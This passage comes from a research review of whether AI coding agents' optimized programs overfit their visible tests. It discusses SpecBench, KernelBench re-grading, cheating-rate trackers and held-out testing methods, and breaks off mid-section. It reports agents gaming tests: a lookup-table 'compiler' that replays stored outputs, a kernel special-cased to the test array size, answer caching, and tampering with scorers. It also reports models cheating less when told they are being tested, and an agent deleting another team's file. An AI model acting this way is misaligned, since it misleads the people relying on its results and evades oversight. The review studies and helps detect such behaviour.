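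The evidence that Codex's core algorithm transferred better is much weaker, because Claude's first program beat two of the three Codex programs on held-out detection and splitting. If the two agents were equally good, Codex would still do at least this well 20% of the time (in four of the 20 possible rankings). A safer conclusion is that Codex's extra tuning did not leave its core algorithm clearly worse than Claude's.

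Askarbekuly and colleagues also made four changes at once, and any of them could have stopped the memorization. Codex had built its special cases from the correct answers in the error reports, so removing those answers may have been enough. Telling the agents about the hidden recordings may also have been enough. In their discussion, the researchers attribute the effect to all four changes together, but in their conclusion they credit "one paragraph of disclosure", which the experiment cannot establish.

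Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 versions of the harness, or 96 searches if each agent ran three per version. The researchers recommend a smaller follow-up that varies only whether the agents are told about the hidden data. The result would be useful because hiding two-fifths of the recordings leaves an agent with less to learn from, while adding a paragraph to the instructions does not.

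### SpecBench

In SpecBench, an agent builds a program from a written specification, starter code and visible tests. The reference programs for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for JSON (a common text format for data), to 110,000 lines, for the core of an operating system.

The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows, and a third might filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, and the reference programs pass both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as

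$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passes.

The experiments included about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that can use many language models. Each agent worked under three search strategies. "Linear" always builds on the latest version. "Autoresearch", named after Karpathy's loop, also refines one line of versions but keeps the best version. AIDE explores several branches and extends the one with the highest visible score.

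Most combinations of agent and strategy passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. No single strategy prevented the problem for every agent.

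### Larger programs, larger gaps

Gaps tended to be wider for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises by about 27 points when the reference program is ten times longer, or about 8 points when it is twice as long. Their abstract gives the figure as 28 points without mentioning the percentile, so a reader could mistake it for the growth of the typical gap.

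The fit is also weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.21, so program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into parts. Still, no run on a task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, whereas gaps reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

Length may not be the cause. The small tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines. The large ones average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or little more than one per thousand, so far more of a large program's behavior is not covered by any visible test. The languages differ too, with seven of the nine smallest tasks using Python and all the largest using C or Go. Agents also had only ten minutes for each step, or twenty for compilers, so some of the larger programs may have been unfinished.

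An obvious remedy is to let the agent see tests of combined features. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two stages, first adding some combinations to the visible tests and then adding ones about as difficult as the hidden tests, which stayed the same. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when they added combinations. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop equals about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

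Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help when an agent can combine the features but has had no signal to do so. The compiler's parts depend closely on one another, and the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set of tests because a change that fixed one part could conflict with another.

### The lookup-table compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. In one SpecBench run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

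In another version from the same run, Codex replaced the compiler with a table. It ran the visible test programs through the GCC compiler and stored their outputs in 2,900 lines of code. Given a C program, the new "compiler" computed a hash, a number that identifies the text, and looked it up in the table. It then produced instructions that printed the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

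AIDE chose the table because its visible score was higher, at 97% compared with 53%. Gallego's keep-or-discard rule would have led to the same choice. By Schneider and colleagues' measure, this is an extreme case of overtuning, since the search selected a compiler that worked on no new programs over one that worked on many.

Five hidden tests would probably have caught this. If the real compiler has a 43% chance of passing each one, it would pass at least one of the five 94% of the time, while the table would likely fail them all.

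### Claude's C compiler

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, which nobody had tuned on SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program under continuous human supervision. The work relied on GCC's "torture" tests, more than 900 C programs that check whether a compiler gives the right results, and the finished compiler passes them all.

On SpecBench, Claude's compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Compilers that agents built on their own with AIDE had a median gap of 55 points. Claude's compiler passed over 97% of the tests that combine features in a valid program. Almost all its failures came from 61 hidden tests in which the program contains a mistake, such as a function call with too many arguments, and the compiler should reject it. Claude's compiler accepted most of these programs. The torture tests contain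 only valid programs, so they had never exposed this weakness.

The 14.5-point gap understates the problem because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture tests, which had already been used in developing this compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149, and the gap on those was about 31 points.

The result is good evidence that a program can work well in areas its tests cover thoroughly and poorly in areas they miss. Zhao and colleagues also take it as evidence that even careful, human-guided development can produce reward hacking. But nobody had used SpecBench's visible tests to build the compiler, so it could not have been built to game them. A positive gap can therefore arise without any optimization against the visible tests.

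### Whether the gap measures gaming

The gaps could also arise without overfitting, because combinations are harder than single features. Suppose a program that has not been tuned to any test handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It passes 95% of single-feature tests but only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of tests that combine five features, a gap of 18 points.

New tests of single features, written in the same way as the visible ones, would separate the two explanations. If $s_{\text{new}}$ is the program's pass rate on those tests, then

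$$s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}} = (s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{new}}) + (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{hidden}}).$$

The difference $s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{new}}$ measures how much the program overfits the visible tests, and $s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$ measures how much worse it does on combinations. SpecBench reports only their sum, $s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$. For the lookup table, nearly all of this gap would be overfitting, since the table would fail any new test. For Claude's compiler, none of the gap should be overfitting, because the compiler wasn't developed against the visible tests.

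Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap accurately measures reward hacking because the hidden tests add no requirements. The reference programs also show that every test can be passed. A program with a large gap can therefore fairly be called incomplete, but the hidden tests it fails may still be difficult.

Several of Zhao and colleagues' own findings favor the explanation based on difficulty. Weaker language models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although both passed nearly all the visible tests. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not share the information they needed. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping rows could not recognize columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking. Showing the agents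 tests of feature combinations also helped on fewer tasks than it should have if missing signals were the whole problem.

A bad program can also have a small gap. Some compilers that agents built had a gap of zero because they did not work at all.

Evidence of gaming is stronger when the difficulty of the task cannot explain the result. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to build a reusable software library and a demonstration that used it. The researchers then replaced every function in the library with one that did nothing. In 12 cases the test scores did not change, because the demonstration contained its own copy of the code. The scores of three other programs, which did use their libraries, collapsed. The agents in the 12 cases had written working code, so the task was not too hard for them, but the code being tested was in the demonstration instead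 of in the library, where the user needed it.

Reading an agent's work can also help detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hardcode the answers or edit the tests. A language model that judged the agents' work recognized clear cases of cheating very well, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The judge looks for evidence of a shortcut, which a failed hidden test doesn't necessarily provide, because an honest but incomplete program can fail too.

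The Quran study is easier to interpret because its visible and held-out recordings came from the same users' app and had a similar mix of cases, so a difference between the two scores mostly reflects fitting and chance. SpecBench's gap is better read as a measure of how much a test suite overstates a program's quality, whatever the reason.

### Whether longer searches do harm

Codex's searches in the second Quran study suggest that a long search can mostly waste effort. The shortest search ran eight experiments and ended with a visible score of 0.045. The other two ran 20 and 22 experiments and got it down to about 0.008. On held-out detection and splitting, however, the short search had an error of 0.088 and the long ones 0.087 and 0.079. The extra experiments brought little or no benefit on new recordings but did no visible damage, a result Askarbekuly and colleagues describe as "wasted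 effort".

Searches that stopped very early had higher held-out error. Claude's longest search, with 12 experiments, had about half to two-thirds the held-out error of its two shorter ones. A collaborator also ran the agent Cursor on the same harness, where it stopped after five to nine experiments. Its held-out error on detection and splitting averaged 0.273, more than three times Codex's. Cursor chose its language models automatically, so the models may explain part of the difference.

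As in Gallego's study, only the final programs have held-out scores, so it is unclear whether late changes made Codex's programs slightly worse on new recordings. The researchers have published every version from every search, along with the data, so others could check.

In SpecBench, the gap persisted as searches went on. The typical gap widened in the later steps with AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The worst gaps often grew. Zhao and colleagues conclude that more search can preserve or amplify reward hacking.

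The gap can widen even as the program improves. If a program goes from 60% to 95% on visible tests and from 50% to 60% on hidden ones, its gap grows from 10 points to 35. Finding out whether the extra search did harm requires tracking the hidden score. In the lookup-table case, the hidden score fell from 43% to zero, so the extra search clearly did harm.

In an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to SpecBench, agents optimized 43 GPU kernels in searches of 100 steps. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself. The researchers then put each kernel into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to hacking that compounds as the search goes on.

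Part of the increase could come from real gains that are too small to detect in training speed. The study counts any kernel that does not speed up training as hacked. If a kernel takes up 5% of the training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only 2.6%, which a small measurement error could hide. A longer search also finds visible gains on more tasks, so more tasks can be counted as hacked even if no earlier gain gets worse. The figures do show that a kernel's speedup in isolation was a poor guide to the speed of the whole model.

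The team also asked the agent to review its own search for signs of hacking whenever the visible score improved. This lowered the share of hacked optimizations from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the ALE-Bench programming contests.

In the first Quran study, Codex added special cases to an algorithm that already worked, so most new recordings would still reach the general code. The lookup table replaced the general code. Longer search is therefore likely to be more dangerous when a candidate can get a high visible score without doing the job. Both studies are consistent with later search steps usually bringing no improvement and occasionally ruining the program, but neither has enough held-out scores from during the search to estimate how often each happens.

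### Test gaming in the newest models

Most of the agents in these experiments ran on language models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and some newer models appear to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, December 6, 2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan.

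The tracker's reward-hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
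| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan's test covers a broader range of behavior than overfitting. Under its definition, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent supposed to free storage deleted a large file that another team was using. An agent that never does any of these things could still write a kernel that is fast only at the tested sizes.

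Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all of them cheated. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on another set of cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts under ordinary instructions. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found rates of 0.3% and 3.4%, although they counted in different ways. In Kouremetis's audit, the strictest instructions reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions.

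Long searches often keep a record of earlier attempts, and that record may encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In an optimization loop, an incumbent that contains a shortcut is much like an accepted cheat, because every later proposal starts from it. Vaid did not test loops of that kind.

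A low measured cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan measured 4.1% for both. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

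One of peralice's tests more closely resembles the searches in Gallego's study. In that test, Fable 5.2 had to speed up a graph-matching routine in a popular Python library, and the task's scoring had known flaws. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the code that the harness timed and tailored several optimizations to the inputs used for scoring.

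## Re-grading AI-written code on new inputs and machines

The controlled experiments each began with new searches. Re-grading finished programs under different conditions takes fewer resources, and researchers have done it for hundreds of programs at a time. A second grading can change the inputs, the machine, the number of timing runs or the baseline program. Not all of these changes reveal overfitting, and some studies make several at once, so a lower average speedup can have more than one cause.

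### New input values and a stronger baseline

KernelBench is a set of 250 tasks in which a language model writes GPU kernels to replace PyTorch code, ranging from single operations to complete models. *KernelBench-Verified* graded kernels from seven models under the original rules and again under stricter ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup over PyTorch of 1.43 under the original rules but only 0.88 under the stricter ones, which means its kernels were about 14% slower than PyTorch.

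Much of that fall came from a better baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, called Tensor Cores. One line of PyTorch code turns them on for ordinary 32-bit numbers, with a small loss of precision, but the original benchmark left them off. A kernel that used them could look much faster than PyTorch, even though any user could get the same gain from that one line. Correcting the baseline removes this inflated gain, but it doesn't show whether a kernel is overfitted to the test inputs, because the kernel runs exactly as before.

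The original inputs were mostly random numbers between 0 and 1. The hidden tests also multiplied them by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, but kept the arrays the same size. Each model had written five kernels per task, and the fastest one that passed every test counted.

On the single-operation tasks, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the stronger baseline lowered it to 0.90. On chains of operations, the baseline alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. The hidden tests affected only two of the 50 complete-model tasks. These figures suggest that the hidden tests alone would have reduced the overall speedup from 1.43 to only about 1.3.

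On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one of the seven models failed the re-grading. This figure combines failures from all seven, so the rate for any single model is lower.

The most extreme failure was on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. All the original test numbers were positive, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged if the array measured exactly 4,096 by 393,216, as in the test, which made it 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For any other size, it did the proper computation, so it would have passed a correctness test that changed only the size. It failed when given negative numbers at the original size. Because the average speedup is a geometric mean over about 100 tasks, this kernel raised it by about 6% compared with a kernel that only matched PyTorch ($374^{1/100} \approx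 1.06$).

Other failures look accidental. In a task that normalizes groups of numbers, GPT-5.5 computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This takes fewer passes over the data, but it can lose most of the accurate digits when the two terms are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

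Some faulty kernels passed all the hidden tests. One, written by the model Kimi K2.6, paired predictions with the wrong targets, but the task averages the result over a billion random entries, so the mistake hardly changed the output. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026), a later benchmark for agents that speed up programs, reports that on 14 KernelBench tasks even an answer that ignores its input passes the stricter check. The hidden tests therefore give a lower bound on how many kernels depend on the original inputs.

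The tests also cannot detect a kernel that is always correct but fast only on some data, because *KernelBench-Verified* timed kernels only on the original inputs. GPT-5.5's kernel for running products multiplies along rows of 32,768 numbers and stops once the product is too small to represent, since every later entry is then zero. With numbers between 0 and 1, this happens within about 150 steps, and the kernel was 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Two AI judges called it a hack, but its output is right for any finite numbers. Stopping early would save no time on rows whose product never reaches zero. Tripling the inputs would usually have produced such rows, but the testers had dropped that variant for this task because PyTorch gave no usable result on it.

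Each of these kernels was a single reply, without feedback, to a prompt that included the code for generating the test inputs. A model that can read those inputs can therefore overfit to them on its first attempt, without a long search.

The 0.88 also applies to only one number format. PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default for BF16, a 16-bit format, so the original baseline problem does not arise. GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations were on average 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch in BF16, compared with 0.85 times in the 32-bit format. Matrix multiplications take less time in BF16, so the memory traffic that a good kernel saves makes up more of the total running time.

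### Thirty timings instead of one

Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, repeated the measurements on the same inputs. They examined 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of short Python functions. Each task has a standard solution and another labeled as faster. The benchmarks' designers had timed solutions between one and six times. Le and colleagues ran each solution 30 times on one desktop computer and found that only 94 of the supposedly faster ones, or 6.11%, were significantly faster.

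A test at the 5% level would flag about 77 pairs by chance even if no pair truly differed in speed. But 92 of the 94 differences were large, and chance rarely produces large differences, so most of these gains are probably real.

Budanaz and colleagues cite the 6.11% figure as evidence that reported speedups are often unreliable, but it does not measure how often agents' gains disappear. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, wrote the faster solutions for 1,000 of the tasks, and people wrote the rest. None of these solutions came from an optimization loop, and the inputs did not change.

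To find out why so few solutions were faster, Le and colleagues read a sample of 308 pairs with no significant difference in speed. In 99 of them, the supposedly faster solution had no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those the two programs were identical. In the other 209, it used an algorithm or data structure that should save time, but the test inputs were too small for it to matter. For example, one task asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every triple and the better one only goes through the pairs, but the longest list in the tests had six numbers, which make only 20 triples.

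Le and colleagues then had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 of the tasks that had shown no gain. A significant gain appeared in 24% of them with one model's tests and 25% with another's. This is the reverse of overfitting, because the gain appears only outside the original test environment. Tests that miss a gain would still mislead an optimization loop. If the test lists have only six numbers, for example, a much better algorithm scores about the same as the old one, and timing noise can decide which version the loop keeps.

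### Reference patches on four cloud machines

Benchmarks for coding agents often use improvements that people have already made to real software. The agent receives the code from before the improvement, and the benchmark compares its result with the human version, called the reference patch. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested whether those reference patches still sped up the code on other machines. They ran each of the 740 patches from three benchmarks three times on four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but their chips were from different generations and included both Intel and AMD models.

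| Benchmark | Patches | Faster than the old code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

Each benchmark sets a minimum improvement for the patches it includes. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2x on every selected test. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%, and SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the new running time.

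The GSO figures depend heavily on the rule. Fifty-two of the patches made the code faster in every replay but failed to meet the rule at least once. Requiring success in all 12 replays is itself demanding, because a patch with an independent 95% chance of meeting the rule in each replay would meet it in all 12 only 54% of the time.

These results are about the benchmarks rather than agents, because software engineers wrote the patches for their own projects. The benchmarks' designers collected the patches later, so the patches cannot have been tuned to the benchmarks' tests. However, the designers kept only patches that passed a rule in their own measurements. Because those measurements were noisy, some patches probably passed partly by luck and fell short when Chen and colleagues measured them again. The totals also do not separate the effect of changing machines from the effect of remeasuring,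 since one of the four machine types was the one that GSO's and SWE-fficiency's designers had used.

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings were the steadiest. The typical patch's result had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across replays, compared with 3.8 for GSO and 2.4 for SWE-fficiency. But the median SWE-Perf patch changed the running time by only 0.03%, so a tiny shift in timing could turn a gain into a loss. SWE-Perf times the projects' ordinary unit tests, which mainly check correctness and may spend little time in the improved code, while the other two benchmarks use workloads meant to show the speedup. SWE-Perf's score also counts only the part of a gain that its statistical test supports, so the actual improvements may be somewhat larger than 0.03%.

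An agent that solves a SWE-Perf task could gain or lose credit because of the machine it ran on. Researchers would have to replay the agents' patches on other machines to find out whether agents overfit to one machine.

### Agents' programs on a second machine

Budanaz and colleagues had agents using three models with publicly available weights optimize short computational loops for an AMD MI300A, which combines a processor and a GPU. The agents had up to 50 million tokens per task, and the slowest searches took as long as 32 hours. The researchers then graded the final programs on a different machine, an Nvidia GH200, which has a 72-core Arm processor and an H100 GPU.

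They first left out programs that used features of the original device. This removed 29% of the C programs, because they contained x86 instructions that an Arm processor cannot run. The fourth column below includes the excluded programs as failures.

| Language | Left out as device-specific | Correct among the rest | Correct among all | Rank correlation of speedups | Average speedup, relative to the first machine |
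|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 99% | about 70% | 0.96 | 1.61× |
| Fortran | 0% | 93% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40× |
| HIP (GPU) | 25% | 95% | about 71% | 0.84 | 1.16× |
| Triton (GPU) | 4% | 98% | about 94% | 0.95 | 1.09× |

Leaving those programs out is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether portable code stays correct. Using a chip's special instructions makes sense when the program will stay on that chip, and if it doesn't compile elsewhere, the failure is at least visible. But someone who gives an agent only one machine and wants to run its C program on another should expect a success rate closer to 70% than 99% for a move like this one.

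The speed results are encouraging but less direct. A rank correlation close to 1 means that the tasks with the largest speedups on the first machine also had the largest on the second, but it would stay the same if every speedup were halved. It could also stay high if a few programs became slower than the original, especially when speedups vary as widely as they did here, from 0.51 to almost 100 in 20 searches by the same model on a text-matching task.

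The average speedup rose on the new machine in all four languages. For C, it rose because the baseline, produced by the Python compiler Numba, didn't use the 72 cores as well as the agents' programs did and was slow in comparison. The programs still kept their advantage over the baseline on an unfamiliar machine. Most of the gains that carried over on these loops seem to have come from general improvements, such as dividing the work among cores.

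### Programs fitted to the way inputs are made

The same study shows how agents' programs can depend on test inputs. Budanaz and colleagues' harness normally varies the inputs between timing runs. When they kept the inputs fixed, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program to sum an array that appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the baseline. The program stored its answer and reused it when the array's memory address and a few sampled values matched. On new inputs it was still 20 times as fast as the baseline, so the fixed inputs had exaggerated the speedup about 265-fold.

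Re-grading with new random numbers does not always expose overfitting. Another task asks for the first number in a list that exceeds a threshold. The agents could read the code that generated the test lists, which always placed the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way along. Twelve of the 36 final programs searched that stretch first and returned any match they found there. Qwen3.8-27B wrote seven of these programs, Kimi-K2.7 wrote five, and OSS-120B wrote none.

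These programs were correct on every list the generator could make, so testing them on more of its lists would not have revealed the error. They failed whenever an earlier number also exceeded the threshold. Searching the likely stretch first would have worked if the programs had then checked the numbers before it. Gallego's bound could not have ruled out this failure either, because it covers only data from the same source as the tests.

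Budanaz and colleagues graded the task with a generator that puts a second, earlier match in every list. With it, the harness rejected 35 of 84 programs, 33 of them because of the earlier match. In one set of runs that used this generator, all seven programs were correct and ran 2.6 to 56 times as fast as the baseline, so the shortcut was not necessary for a large gain.

### Optimized code in production

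Programs in daily use receive inputs that nobody chose for a test. The best-documented examples of AI-written programs in daily use come from AlphaEvolve (2025), a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version.

One search looked for a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. If a machine runs out of memory while much of its processor is idle, the idle capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve tested rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. For a given job and machine, let $c$ be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The winning rule sends the job to the machine with the highest value of

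$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The two fractions favor machines where the job would use similar shares of both resources, so that neither runs out long before the other.

Google then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. The new rule did better than the existing one, so Google introduced it across all its data centers, where measurements agreed with the simulator. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the rule had been in use for over a year. A year of use is a harder test than any fixed set of workloads, because demand changes. The rule's form may also have helped, since a formula with four terms has little room to fit the details of particular workloads.

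In another search, AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that would choose a good tile size for every matrix shape in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. Google collected shapes from the kernel's actual users, gave half to the search and kept the other half for testing. This split tests whether the rule works for new shapes of the kind Google uses, which is all this application needs. According to Google Cloud, the kernel became 23% faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which is consistent with the kernel having accounted for about 5% of the training time.

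Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar case, a system that writes kernels for the company's various AI chips. One of its kernels was at least as fast as the baseline in every configuration tested, and usually 1.2 to 2.0 times as fast. This is evidence of transfer only for configurations that the search had not already timed.

Such reports are rare. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds that only one of the cluster-scheduling systems it covers, AlphaEvolve, has a reported production deployment. These cases show that a long automated search can produce lasting gains, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because there are few of them and companies tend to publish their successes.

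### Why the studies disagree

Gallego's experiment and Budanaz and colleagues' study agree closely on correctness. In Budanaz and colleagues' study, 93 to 99% of portable programs stayed correct. In Gallego's, 51 of the 53 winning kernels (96%) would have passed if correct output had been enough. Gallego's reported failure rate was higher, at 30%, because kernels also had to keep a speedup of at least 5%.

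How well code appears to transfer also depends on what it is compared with. When Sharma and colleagues moved tuned matrix-multiplication settings to another GPU, the settings kept an average of 77% of the best possible speed. Budanaz and colleagues compared programs with a baseline on the new machine, not with the best version possible there. A program could appear to transfer well because it ran ten times as fast as that baseline, yet still reach only half the speed that tuning for the new chip would give.

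Averages can also mislead when they leave out failures. In *KernelBench-Verified*, a tenfold stricter limit on numerical error raised GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations from 0.90 to 1.25, though no kernel became faster. The average rose because correctness fell from 99% to 83%, and many of the kernels that dropped out of the average were slow.

A program may work well on new machines but fail on new inputs, or the reverse. The ReLU shortcut would probably be just as quick on another GPU if the inputs stayed positive and the same size. A program full of x86 instructions may handle every input but not run at all on an Arm processor. A high pass rate on a second machine is therefore not evidence that a program can handle new kinds of data.

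The studies also graded different kinds of code. People wrote the patches that Chen and colleagues replayed, the Python solutions came from people or an early model, and the KernelBench kernels were each written in a single reply. Of the re-grading studies described here, only *HPCAgent-Bench* tested programs that agents had improved over many rounds, and its second-machine test covered only short loops. There is therefore much less evidence about long-running agents than the thousands of re-graded programs might suggest.

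## How well the detection methods work

No single test would have caught every failure in the re-graded programs. An engineer can run a finished program in new environments, time it again, search its code, read the agent's log or ask a language model to judge it. These methods find different kinds of overfitting, and the effort they require ranges from one extra run to an expert reading a long log.

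### Choosing a held-out environment

A held-out test can detect that an agent depends on a property of its environment only if the test changes that property. The last example in the table is hypothetical, and the others come from the studies already described.

| What changes | What the test can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | Stored answers | An array sum fell from 5,309 to 20 times the baseline speed |
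| Input size | Special code for the tested sizes | A Fourier transform fell from 2.95 to 0.23 times the original speed |
| Distribution of the data | A method that suits only the test data | Bucket sums fell from 6.87 to 1.02 times the original speed |
| Mode of use | Code that the search never ran | A multiplication kernel fell from 2.10 to 0.34 times the original speed |
| Machine | Instructions or tuning for one chip | 29% of C programs used x86 instructions, which an Arm chip cannot run |
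| Load | Reliance on an otherwise idle machine | A lookup table fits in the cache only while nothing else is running |

Testing with new values, sizes and distributions takes little work, because the engineer only has to run the finished program again. Testing on a second machine takes more, because someone has to obtain it and rebuild the software there. The most realistic way to test load is to run the program inside the larger system it belongs to.

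A held-out setting loses its value if the agent can guess it. A test that uses a modulus from a published cryptographic standard, for example, partly measures what the model remembers. Gallego found that the most reliable tests changed something a model can't look up, such as the distribution of the data or the number of copies of a routine in each thread.

Held-out problem sizes should not be powers of two, because programmers and language models both favor them. GPT-5.5's kernels for a magnetism simulation and a fluid simulation both had special code for power-of-two grids. The held-out grids were 1,536 and 192 cells wide, so both kernels fell back on general code and lost their gains. A power of two might have matched one of the special branches. The two kernels ran at 0.88 and 1.01 times the original speed, which is close to timing noise, so they are only weak evidence for this advice.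 A stronger precaution is to draw the size at random after the search ends. The engineer should also time the original program at that size, because an awkward size can slow down any program.

Testing only for correctness would have missed most of the failures Gallego reported. Of the 16 winning kernels that failed to transfer, 14 gave correct output on the held-out setting, and 10 of those were slower than the original. So the held-out test has to measure speed too. If a gain disappears, the engineer should also check whether a speedup was possible on that hardware.

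An average over several held-out settings can hide a failure. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that becomes 1,000 times as fast on one test but takes ten times as long on another. The geometric mean of the two speedups, 1,000 and 0.1, is 10, which looks excellent. The GSO benchmark uses the harmonic mean, which is about 0.2. This is the overall speedup for a user who originally spent equal time on the two tests and now waits five times as long in total.

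### How a holdout wears out

A held-out environment becomes less reliable for detecting overfitting once its results influence the search. Suppose an engineer tests each finished program on one held-out size, discards the failures and starts a new search after each one. If an overfitted program has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such programs passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The reusable holdout and the Ladder slow this loss of reliability by limiting the information each test returns.

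The simplest remedy is to use a new environment for each decision. Random sizes and inputs are easy to regenerate, but the number of chip types is limited. It therefore makes sense to use fresh inputs for earlier checks and save an unused machine for the final decision.

Held-out tests can also show at what point a search went wrong, provided that nobody feeds the results back to the agent. After the final test, Gallego ran each successive incumbent from three searches on the held-out setting. The visible and held-out scores moved together until a kernel that depended on the visible test setting became the incumbent. The visible score then kept rising, but on the held-out setting the kernel became slower than the original or gave wrong output. Three chosen examples can't establish how often this happens, but when it does, an engineer could recover the last good version instead of discarding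 the whole search.

### Fresh inputs from secret seeds

Budanaz and colleagues built a grader for HPCAgent-Bench that renews the inputs automatically:

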